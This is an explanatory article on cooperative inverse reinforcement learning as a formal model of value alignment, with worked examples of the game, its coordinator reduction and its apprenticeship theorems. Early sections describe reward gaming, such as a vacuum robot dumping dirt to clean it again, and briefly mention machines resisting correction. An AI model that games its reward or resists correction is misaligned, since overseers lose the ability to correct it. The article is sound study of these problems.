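# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a formal version of the value alignment problem

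## What is the value alignment problem, and why was inverse reinforcement learning not enough?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a human and a robot who share a goal that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), all then at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI system's actions serve what humans value when nobody can write that down completely. The problem predates the model, and the paper introduces it with a warning from 1960, a Greek myth and the example of a vacuum cleaner.

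### The informal problem

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce things its makers did not put into it. Checkers programs of the day, for example, could already beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He warned that anyone who uses a machine to pursue their aims, and cannot stop it in time, needs to be certain beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

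Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote a shortened version of that sentence, which leaves out Wiener's explanation that people might be unable to interfere because the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that they lack the information to step in before it has finished. This worry is about speed and doesn't require a machine that resists interference. His bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, keeps making bottles until the owner is bankrupt, six months after he should have stopped it. In another example, a machine learns to fight from a war game whose scoring rules don't match the country's goals, and it wins on points but the country does not survive.

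King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and got exactly that. A robot vacuum cleaner can go wrong in the same way. Russell and Norvig (1995) gave an early version of this example in a footnote to their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*. If a cleaning agent is rewarded for the amount of dirt it removes, a clever one will bring in a new load every morning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the version from the 2010 edition, in which the robot earns reward for each act of cleaning, so its best plan is to dump and clean up the same dirt indefinitely.

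These stories bundle together at least four claims, and someone who accepts one of them need not accept the rest.

1. People misstate their objectives. Midas asked for the wrong thing, and so did whoever set the vacuum robot's reward.
2. A capable system pursues the stated objective anyway. The vacuum robot has no fault in its planning. A worse planner would never have found the dumping trick, so added competence makes the outcome worse.
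3. Such a system may resist correction. Wiener comes near this when he writes that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", but his main point is that we may not know until too late when to turn a machine off. That a machine might have reasons of its own to avoid the switch is a further claim, which Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors took up in a later paper.
4. Human values are hard to write down. A careful person who never misspoke would still run into this. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is difficult to specify how a driver should trade off everything that matters on the road.

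"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) focuses almost entirely on the last claim. It compares the problem with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has desires of their own. A robot has no such desires, the paper argues, so misalignment in AI comes entirely from the robot's lack of information, because if we could characterise the correct reward function, we could program it in. This is a strong claim, and it assumes that a machine will pursue whatever reward function its builders give it.

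### Decisions, beliefs and fallible people

The standard model of planning for a single agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) builds it from four parts. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For a vacuum robot in a one-room flat, the floor is either dirty or clean. An *action* is something the agent can do, and the robot can clean, dump or wait. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. A *reward function* gives a number to each combination of state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

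A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "clean if the floor is dirty, otherwise wait". The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, in which a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right], \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

Suppose the vacuum robot starts with a dirty floor, has a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and earns 1 each time it cleans up dirt. If it cleans once and then waits, it earns 1. If it alternates between cleaning and dumping, it earns 1 at every second step, which sums to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so dumping is the optimal policy. If the robot instead earns 1 for each step at which the floor is clean, cleaning once and waiting earns 9, while the dumping routine earns about 4.7. Only the reward function has changed; the robot and its planning method are the same. But as Russell and Norvig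 point out in their footnote, the cleanliness of the floor is what you want to measure, and it is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, it receives only partial information about the state, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four cells. The goal is in the third cell, and the other three look identical. At first the robot is equally likely to be in any of those three, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It then tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. Updating the belief with Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). A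 robot that had started in the second cell would probably have reached the goal, so that starting point is now much less likely. After a second move east and still no goal, the belief in the last cell rises to 0.736.

Two facts about POMDPs matter for CIRL. The belief is a *sufficient statistic*, which means that once the robot has computed it properly, remembering individual past moves and observations would add nothing. POMDPs also have no separate category of action for gathering information. Stopping to ask for directions takes time but provides knowledge, and the optimal policy accounts for both when maximizing expected reward.

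The hidden part of the state need not be a location. It can be what a person wants. Write θ, the *reward parameter*, for whatever fixes which reward function the person has, and Θ for the set of all values of θ that the model allows. To learn about θ from behaviour, the robot needs a model of how wants turn into actions, and people do not always pick what is best for them. A common choice is the *Boltzmann-rational human*, who picks better actions more often:

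$$P(a\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\lambda Q(a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda Q(a';\theta)}}.$$

Here Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to a person with parameter θ, and λ sets how reliably the person chooses well. Someone who values coffee at 2 and tea at 1 chooses at random when λ = 0, but chooses coffee 73 per cent of the time when λ = 1 and about 95 per cent when λ = 3. Suppose a robot watching this person starts out undecided between these tastes and the opposite ones. If λ = 1, seeing the person choose coffee once raises its belief that they prefer coffee from 50 to 73 per cent, and seeing it a second time raises it to 88. A robot that assumed perfect choice would be certain after the first cup, and would stay wrong permanently if the person actually preferred tea and had chosen coffee by mistake.

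### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

If nobody can write the reward function down, perhaps a machine can learn it by observing behaviour. Planning produces behaviour from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this by inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem in its standard form, as finding the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP.

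In behaviour cloning, a robot that has seen a driver's routes through a city learns to make the same turns at the same corners. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is more ambitious, because it tries to infer the reward function behind those choices. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that a reward function can be more informative than a policy because it can reveal the structure of a task. A robot that has learned that the driver dislikes hills and heavy traffic can plan a sensible route in a district where it has no recordings. IRL also works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that a team working with Google Maps data fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. To their knowledge, this is the largest published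 real-world application of IRL.

There is a well-known difficulty, which is that the problem is *ill-posed*: many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour whatever, since nothing the person could do would be better. Less trivially, take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and alter the true reward r like this:

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,E[h(s')\mid s,a]-h(s).$$

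Here s′ is the next state. Along any route the added terms cancel in expectation, except for −h at the starting point, which is the same for every route. The best policy is therefore the same under r and r_h, and we cannot tell them apart by observing the driver. But the expectation depends on the old road network. Rawat and Rust stress that once the transition probabilities change, the best policies under the two reward functions can differ. The ambiguity therefore causes problems in new situations, which were the reason for learning a reward function instead of copying the policy.

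Ng and Russell chose among the reward functions that could explain an expert's behavior by looking for one under which the expert's policy beats every alternative by a clear margin. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts from a prior distribution over reward functions, treats the expert as Boltzmann-rational, and returns a posterior distribution instead of a single reward function. This looks like the better output for a machine that is supposed to act on people's behalf, because the distribution represents the machine's remaining uncertainty about the reward.

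### The two flaws

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two problems with having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and then maximise it.

The first problem with inverse reinforcement learning is that the robot may adopt the human's reward function as its own. If it infers from a person's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it will try to get coffee for itself. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described such a robot washing its own face and then trying to drink. The robot should instead have the coffee ready while the person is still washing. The solution is to give it the fixed objective of maximising the *human's* reward, and have it learn more about that reward through observation. Hadfield-Menell called this a minor tweak, and he seems right, because the problem only arises if the inferred reward is for "I drink coffee"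 and the robot treats itself as the "I". Defining the states to specify who has the coffee removes most of the problem.

The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person simply does the task well, as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this *demonstration-by-expert*. But doing a task well is often a poor way to teach it, and standard IRL doesn't let the person actively teach or the robot ask questions and experiment. For example, someone who wants a robot to take over making coffee would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and warn it about leaving the pot on the heating plate. The robot would ask what the button with the steam symbol does and try making a cup itself, even if its first attempts were undrinkable.

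Bayes' rule shows why efficient behaviour can teach so little. For two candidate parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and an observed action a,

$$\frac{P(\theta_1\mid a)}{P(\theta_2\mid a)}=\frac{P(a\mid\theta_1)}{P(a\mid\theta_2)}\cdot\frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}.$$

Suppose that under θ₁ the person would drink decaf if the ordinary coffee ran out, and under θ₂ they would rather go without. While there is ordinary coffee, both kinds of person make the same cup in the same way, so the first fraction on the right equals 1 and the robot's belief doesn't change, however many mornings it watches. A person with θ₂ could show the robot their preference by going to the cupboard and shaking their head at the decaf. But a robot running standard IRL would misread this, because it assumes that every action is an efficient step towards something the person values. It would treat the detour as evidence that they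 like opening cupboards.

Replacing the perfect expert with a Boltzmann-rational one does not remove the flaw. A noisy expert departs from the best action at random, so it is still a poor model of a teacher, who deliberately departs from that action in whatever way is most informative to the learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore class the noisy versions of IRL as variations on demonstration-by-expert.

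The assumption is probably close to true for the drivers behind those 110 million trips, since few of them can have chosen their roads in order to instruct an algorithm. It fails when the person knows about the robot and cares what it will do next, as people normally do when they try to tell a machine what they want. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of language. Under IRL, a person cannot use words to describe a goal to the robot and can only show it how they would like it to talk. Describing a goal requires choosing words for their effect on what the listener does later, so a model that allows for this needs two decision-makers, each taking the other into account.

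## How does CIRL turn the problem into a game?

Specifying a game means stating who plays, what each player can do and see, and what reward each receives. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, one human and one robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. Formally, CIRL is a *two-player Markov game with identical payoffs*, which is a Markov decision process where two players act at every step and receive the same reward.

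### The definition

Definition 1 in the paper lists the parts of the game as a tuple:

$$M=\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle.$$

The superscripts H and R stand for human and robot.

| Element | In the model | Informal idea |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of world states; both players see the current one | The situation that person and machine share |
| A^H and A^R | The actions open to the human and to the robot | What each can do, including things the human does only so that the robot will notice |
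| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | A world that both of them change |
| Θ | The set of possible reward parameters; only the human sees the true θ, which never changes | What the person values, which nobody has managed to write down for the machine |
| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | One reward function, which pays both players | Wiener's demand that the machine's purpose be the one we really desire |
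| P₀(s₀, θ) | A probability distribution over the starting state and θ, known to both players | What the machine can assume about people before it has watched this one |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much later benefits count against present ones |

Most of Definition 1 is an ordinary MDP with a second set of actions. It adds a reward parameter, drawn from Θ, that only the human observes, and it gives both players the same reward, R. Neither player states an objective, so King Midas's mistake of asking for the wrong thing can't occur in the game. The definition also has no off switch, so it doesn't capture the worry that a machine might resist correction unless someone adds a switch to the states and actions.

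*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a CIRL game in which a human and a robot make a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat. Tomato soup takes one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing, and both earn 1 if they end up with the meal the human wanted. The human can't tell the robot the recipe, which represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want.

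The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Suppose the counter is empty and θ is soup. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only that soup and a sandwich were equally likely. Both see the counter and choose their actions at the same time. The robot prepares bread, which both recipes need, and the human prepares tomatoes. The transition rule adds one unit of each to the counter, each player sees the other's action, and both receive the same reward for that step. The sandwich recipe has no tomatoes, so the robot now knows that θ is soup. In the next step, one player prepares meat and the other prepares tomatoes, which finishes the soup.

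The paper's phrase for the scoring is that both players "receive" the reward, which is slightly misleading. If the robot could read off its reward after every step, it could often work out θ from the numbers without paying attention to the human at all. But the policies in the paper have no such input:

$$\pi^H:[A^H\times A^R\times S]^*\times\Theta\to A^H,\qquad \pi^R:[A^H\times A^R\times S]^*\to A^R.$$

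The star means a sequence of any length, so each policy takes the whole history of actions and states and returns an action. The human's policy also takes θ, but neither policy takes past rewards. The robot earns the human's reward in the sense that we judge its policy by that reward.

An *optimal policy pair* is the pair with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over the possible draws from P₀. A good pair therefore has to work for people who want sandwiches as well as people who want soup.

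### Why the human teaches and the robot learns

Neither player gets anything for teaching or learning as such. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the shared reward is enough to produce both. To see why, write b for the robot's belief about θ and consider what an action is worth to the human:

$$Q(a^H)=R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)+\gamma\,E\big[V(s',b';\theta)\big].$$

V is the reward still to come when play continues from state s′ and the robot's belief is b′. The human's action affects the reward now and the next state, as in any MDP. It also affects b′, because the robot sees the action and updates its belief. The robot's later actions depend on that belief and earn reward for the human too, so a person who wants soup has a selfish reason to make the robot believe they want soup.

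The expert in standard inverse reinforcement learning leaves b′ out of the calculation. In the kitchen, suppose this expert starts with a random ingredient from their recipe. Someone making a sandwich picks bread half the time, and someone making soup picks it a third of the time, so seeing bread raises the robot's belief in the sandwich from 50 to only 60 per cent. A person who takes the robot into account would start with tomatoes for soup and bread for a sandwich, and then seeing bread would make the robot certain of the sandwich. The person gives up nothing by doing this, since the recipe needed those ingredients anyway. Hadfield-Menell (2021) uses the same kitchen in his dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, and finds that choosing ingredients this way guarantees the meal in two rounds, while a cook who takes less account of the robot may need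 three. The 2016 paper also proves that a human will sometimes give up immediate reward to teach the robot.

The robot's side is simpler. Its reward depends on something it cannot observe, so, as in any POMDP, it benefits from information that would change its next action.

It matters that these incentives come from the reward itself, because a robot with a separate bonus for reducing its uncertainty might keep asking questions after the answers had stopped making a difference. In CIRL, information has no value to either player unless it changes what the robot will do, and with γ = 0 the human has no reason to teach. Research on *optimal teaching*, by contrast, takes efficient learning as the goal. In an earlier model of assistance, published by Fern and three co-authors in 2014, a robot helps a person whose goal it cannot see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this model as a special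 case of CIRL, with the important difference that it makes the human part of the environment. The robot can still infer the goal, but the human makes no decisions and so cannot decide to teach.

### An employee with no desires of their own

In the economists' principal–agent problem, the employer (the *principal*) usually can't see how hard or how well the employee (the *agent*) works, and so pays for something measurable. This can have perverse results, and the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in a 1975 article. Hadfield-Menell repeats one, in which universities reward students for grades while society hopes they will acquire knowledge, and some students organise cheating. Economists have found partial remedies. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when some of an employee's tasks are easier to measure than others, the employer should weaken the incentives for the easily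 measured ones, because strong incentives for those tasks draw effort away from the rest.

CIRL has the same two parties as the standard principal-agent problem, and its definition calls them "a human or principal" and "a robot or agent", but their relationship is very different. The robot has no wish for leisure or money, so there is no need to design a wage or deter cheating. The principal holds the private information and would be glad to communicate it, whereas the employee in the standard problem hides effort from the employer. Both players want the same thing, so the remaining problem is communication.

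The human and the robot share a goal by construction, because the tuple that defines the game gives the robot the human's reward. If training left a machine with aims of its own, the economists' principal–agent model would describe it better. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses the principal–agent framework to argue that alignment is a governance question of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. CIRL has exactly one principal, so under Definition 1 "for whom" always means the human player.

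### Why planning for two players is hard

Having a game is of little use if nobody can work out how to play it well. The natural place for CIRL among existing models is the *decentralised POMDP*, or Dec-POMDP, in which several agents share a reward but each sees only part of what is going on. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000, showed how hard these are. For problems of fixed length, the comparison runs as follows:

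- An MDP is *P-complete*, so the time needed to solve it grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem.
- A POMDP is *PSPACE-complete*. An algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, but probably not in polynomial time.
- A Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is *NEXP-complete*. Writing down a solution may take exponentially many steps, and so may checking it. No polynomial-time algorithm exists, and any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

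The proof helps show where the difficulty comes from by turning a tiling puzzle into a game. Each of two players sees one position on an enormous grid, doesn't know which position the other sees, and must name a tile for it. They lose if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling, for example because the positions are neighbours and the tiles clash. To be sure of winning, they must agree beforehand on a tile for every position, which means solving the whole puzzle. A player in a Dec-POMDP must likewise prepare for everything the other might have seen. Hadfield-Menell attributes the difficulty to beliefs about beliefs, because each agent must keep track of what the others might know. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) similarly explains the jump from PSPACE to NEXP by the lack of a common belief state, and adds that a channel making every observation public would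 turn the problem back into a centralised one.

In CIRL, both players see the state and each other's actions. The only private observation in the game comes before play begins, when the human sees the reward parameter θ.

### The coordinator

Theorem 1 uses this with a construction from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) describes a *coordinator* who sees only what all the controllers know in common. The coordinator gives each controller a *prescription*, a rule of the form "if you have seen this, do that", and the controller applies it to its private information. The coordinator prescribes rules rather than actions because the right action may depend on something only that controller has seen.

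Their smallest example has two controllers. Each sees a shared signal and a private one, both either 0 or 1, and picks one of two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four signal combinations, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can handle the two values of the shared signal separately. For each value, each controller has four possible prescriptions, which gives 16 pairs, so the coordinator checks 32 pairs in total instead of 256.

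In CIRL, only the human has private information, namely θ. The robot's prescription is therefore just an action, while the human's is a rule δ that assigns an action to every value in Θ. In the kitchen, the coordinator might tell the human to prepare bread if they want a sandwich and tomatoes if they want soup, and tell the robot to prepare bread. It then watches which ingredient the human prepares, learns something about θ, and issues the next pair of instructions.

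With a single decision-maker, the problem is now a POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), its actions are pairs (δ, a^R), and what it observes is the human's action along with the new world state. By Theorem 1, for any CIRL game there is a POMDP of this kind whose state space has size

$$|S_C|=|S|\cdot|\Theta|,$$

and for every policy pair in the game there is a coordinator policy that earns the same sum of rewards. In the kitchen, with zero, one or two units of each of three ingredients, there are 27 world states and two recipes, so the coordinator has 54 states to reckon with. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would have to include each player's history of observations, which gets longer at every step. This is the source of the exponential saving that the paper claims.

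The proof converts policy pairs into coordinator policies and back. Take any policy pair and any history h of the game so far. The coordinator has also seen h, so it can compute the robot's action from π^R and prescribe the rule δ(θ) = π^H(h, θ) to the human. Play then goes exactly as it would have gone without a coordinator. This direction is enough for the theorem as stated, but planning also requires the reverse, since a coordinator policy would be useless if the players could not carry it out. They can do so without an actual coordinator, as long as both know the policy, because it uses only public information and each player can work out privately what the coordinator would say at every step. A conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper objected to this step because the coordinator's instructions include a rule for the human. The objection seems answerable, because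 the robot can compute that rule without knowing which θ the human will apply it to.

Corollary 1 follows quickly. An optimal policy in a POMDP needs only the current belief, and the coordinator's belief concerns θ alone, since it can see s. The robot has seen everything the coordinator has seen, so their beliefs are identical. Optimal policies therefore exist in the form

$$\pi^{H*}:S\times\Delta_\Theta\times\Theta\to A^H,\qquad \pi^{R*}:S\times\Delta_\Theta\to A^R,$$

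where Δ_Θ is the set of probability distributions over Θ. The robot can throw away the history and keep its belief. The human needs the state, θ and the robot's belief, which they can compute because they saw every move the robot learned from. The endless regress of beliefs about beliefs never starts.

When the human follows the rule δ, updating is also easy. After seeing the action a^H, the robot sets the probability of every θ with δ(θ) ≠ a^H to zero and rescales the rest. The result depends on δ, so the robot has to know the rule. This is why bread could leave the robot 60 per cent sure with one cook and certain with another.

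### What the coordinator still has to search

The hidden state has stayed small, but the coordinator's menu of actions has not. At every step it must choose a rule from Θ to human actions together with an action for the robot, which gives |A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R| possibilities, as Malik and colleagues point out. For the kitchen this is 4² · 4 = 64. A person with 5 available actions and 10 possible values of θ already has

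$$5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$$

possible rules, and a robot with 5 actions of its own brings the total to almost 49 million choices per step. Doubling the size of Θ doubles the number of hidden states but squares the number of rules. Exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, so this form of the problem is hopeless for anything but tiny games. The people who most need a large Θ are those who take seriously how varied human values are, and for them the reduction is least helpful.

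Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the larger action space and say that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging". They argue that the theorem shows CIRL is much easier to solve than general Dec-POMDPs and justifies approximate methods that track only the robot's belief. Both points seem fair, and later work supports the second, since Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the human's rules at all.

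### An optimal pair is not a solved game

A more basic gap between the theorem and a usable robot is that the coordinator picks policies for both the human and the robot, but a robotics company can install only the robot's. The optimal policy pair is the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality" and that finding an optimal pair is therefore not the same as solving the game. Two independent agents still have to arrive at compatible policies.

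The players may not reach an optimal pair of policies by adjusting to each other. A pair is a *Nash equilibrium* if each policy is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Every optimal pair in CIRL is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some bad pairs, as Hadfield-Menell proves with an example about lava. A person demonstrates routes to a robot on ground where lava plays no part. The robot must then choose between terrain with lava and terrain without. There are two equally likely kinds of people, who differ only in whether they like lava, and each kind has several equally good routes to demonstrate.

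Suppose the person picks among the good routes at random. The robot then learns nothing about whether the person likes lava and can do no better than toss a coin. If the robot ignores the route, the person gains nothing by choosing it more carefully, so neither can do better by changing strategy alone. But they could have used the routes as a code, with one route for people who like lava and another for people who don't. The person would lose nothing by using this code, and the robot would always choose correctly. If a right choice scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, the coin-tossing pair averages 0 and the pair with the code gets 1.

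The reverse code works just as well, so there are at least two optimal pairs. The robot reads the same demonstration one way in the first pair and the opposite way in the second. A person using one code with a robot that expects the other gets −1 every time, which is worse than if neither had tried to communicate. Definition 1 doesn't favour either code, and the 2016 paper leaves the choice among optimal pairs to future work in a footnote.

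## What did the paper show about teaching a robot?

When two players can't be sure of arriving at compatible policies, one approach is to fix one player's policy and work out the other's best response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this for *apprenticeship learning*, in which a robot watches a human perform a task and later has to perform it alone. They start with a human who demonstrates like an expert and find the robot's best response. Then they fix the robot's policy and show that the human should sometimes not demonstrate like an expert, even though the robot assumes that they will.

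### A lesson, then a job

An *apprenticeship CIRL game*, or ACIRL, is a turn-based CIRL game with two phases. In the *learning phase*, the human and the robot both act. In the *deployment phase*, the robot acts alone. Everything else is as in Definition 1.

The paper's example is a workshop that makes office supplies. The human's preference between paperclips and staples is a number θ between 0 and 1, and a batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth

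$$R=\theta p+(1-\theta)q.$$

At θ = 0 only staples count, at θ = 1 only paperclips do, and at θ = 0.5 they count equally. The robot starts with a uniform belief over θ between 0 and 1. Each phase is a single action. The human goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips, written with paperclips first as (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0). The robot then chooses between making 90 staples (0,90), 50 of each (50,50), or 90 paperclips (90,0).

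The human makes two items whatever they choose, but the robot makes 100 if it mixes the two kinds and only 90 if it doesn't. So someone who very slightly prefers staples does best to make two staples themselves, but would rather have the robot make 50 of each.

### Theorem 2: act on the average

What should the robot do with its belief once the lesson is over? It will see no more of the human's actions, so its belief b stays as it is for the whole of the deployment phase. The expected return of a robot policy π is then

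$$E_{\theta\sim b}\,E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]=E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\bar R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad \bar R(s,a)=E_{\theta\sim b}[R(s,a;\theta)].$$

The right-hand side is the return in an ordinary MDP whose reward function is the average of all the candidates, weighted by the robot's belief. Theorem 2 puts this in terms of θ, stating that the optimal robot policy in the deployment phase maximises reward in the MDP given by the mean θ. The short proof relies on a result from Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper on Bayesian IRL. Averaging θ is equivalent to averaging the reward function only if the reward is linear in θ, as it is in the workshop and in the paper's experiments. For other games, one can read "mean θ" as "mean reward function".

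Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that knows this rule and sees two staples believes θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It should act as if θ were 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75, the mixed batch 50 and ninety paperclips 15, so the robot makes ninety staples.

In deployment, this choice depends only on the average of the robot's belief about θ, not on its spread. A robot that is certain that θ is 0.5 makes 50 of each, and so does a robot that has learned nothing and still thinks every θ equally likely. Uncertainty can change what the robot does in the learning phase, when it can still find out more about θ.

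Theorem 2 also shows that standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is part of the robot's best response in the game, provided that the human demonstrates like an expert. The robot uses IRL to compute its belief about θ during the lesson, and then maximises reward for the mean θ.

### Theorem 3: the expert has a reason to deviate

Write π^E for the expert's policy, which takes the highest immediate reward, and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. Theorem 3 is that there are apprenticeship games in which

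$$\mathbf{br}(\mathbf{br}(\pi^E))\neq\pi^E.$$

If the robot responds as well as possible to a human who acts as an expert, the human may do better by acting differently. In that case, the pairing of an expert with an IRL robot is not a Nash equilibrium.

The workshop example proves this. An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples believes θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so the best batch is 90 staples. If the robot sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each. A human who knows how the robot will respond is in effect choosing between totals of 92 staples, 92 paperclips, or 51 of each.

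| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward | At θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | (0,90) | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| (1,1) | (50,50) | 51 | 51.00 |
| (2,0) | (90,0) | 92θ | 45.08 |

The first two totals are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives a lower threshold of θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper threshold is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these thresholds, the human's best response is to make one of each, while the expert would do so only at a single value of θ.

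The paper gives these thresholds, and the human's gain from deviating can be calculated from its payoffs. At θ = 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02 to the human and making one paperclip and one staple is worth 1, so the human gives up 0.02 to teach the robot. The robot then makes a batch worth 50 instead of 45.9, which leaves the human with a net gain of 4.08.

Averaged over the uniform prior, the benefit is much smaller. The expert and the IRL robot together earn 69, and the human's deviation adds 25/92, or about 0.27, an improvement of 0.4 per cent. The improvement is small because there was little to gain in this workshop. Even if the robot could read θ directly and the human made whatever they liked best, the total would rise by only 0.278, so a single well-chosen demonstration captures about 98 per cent of what perfect knowledge would add. The remainder comes partly from people with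 θ just above 4/9, who would prefer the mixed batch, but not by enough to justify the reward they would lose by teaching the robot.

It is odd to call this teaching, because it can leave the robot with a false belief. When a human with θ = 0.49 makes one of each, the IRL robot becomes certain that θ is 0.5. The human has exploited the robot's mistaken model of them to get the right batch. A robot that understood the new rule would believe only that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Its mean estimate of θ would still be 0.5, so it would still make 50 of each. Its responses to the other two demonstrations wouldn't change either, so the new pair of policies is an equilibrium, and the robot's false belief does no harm in this case.

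Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, and that a system that treats those demonstrations as expert behaviour is built on a false assumption about its users. To warn about such assumptions, they cite the investigation of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses.

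### Does the result depend on unequal abilities?

The human in the workshop makes two items and the robot makes up to a hundred. A reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper asked whether this difference caused the deviation, and what would happen if both had the same actions.

In this example, the human no longer needs to deviate from what the expert does if the robot has the same options as the human, (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0). A human who makes two staples gets two more from the robot, for a total value of 4(1 − θ). Making one of each gives a total of 2. The first total is larger for every θ below 0.5, so the human should make two staples, as the expert does.

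If the robot will face exactly the same choice as the human did, with the same payoffs, then the best action for the human is also the best action for the robot. The robot therefore needs nothing beyond an expert demonstration, which it can simply copy.

This doesn't refute Theorem 3, which is only that some games have a profitable deviation. The theorem doesn't depend on the unequal menus either. Both players could choose from the same three actions, "staples", "mixed" and "paperclips", if the workshop had hand tools in the first round and a large machine in the second. The round number is already part of the world state, so the output can depend on it. The totals in the table and the thresholds would stay the same. The theorem applies when the robot will face a decision that differs from the human's in some way that matters. That difference can come from different abilities or from a new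 situation, and people usually train a robot to cope with situations that the lesson didn't cover.

### Computing an instructive demonstration

With three possible demonstrations the best one is easy to find by trying them all. A route through a map has far too many alternatives for that, and planning over the robot's possible beliefs is expensive, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an approximation for rewards that are linear in θ:

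$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)=\phi(s)^\top\theta.$$

Here φ(s) is a list of *features* of the state, such as how close it is to certain landmarks, and θ gives each feature a weight. Adding up the features along a route τ gives its *feature counts* φ(τ), and the reward for the route is φ(τ)ᵀθ. Two policies with the same expected feature counts therefore earn the same expected reward, whatever θ is. Abbeel and Ng used this fact in their work on apprenticeship learning. Together with Theorem 2, it implies that a robot that assumes the human is an expert should try to match the feature counts it saw in the lesson.

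A human who knows this can work backwards. They first compute φ_θ, the feature counts that the true θ would produce on average, and then look for a single route that resembles them without giving up too much reward:

$$\tau^H\leftarrow\underset{\tau}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\;\phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the reward the human earns during the demonstration. The second penalizes showing the robot the wrong mixture of features, and η sets the weight of that penalty. With η = 0, the rule gives the expert's route.

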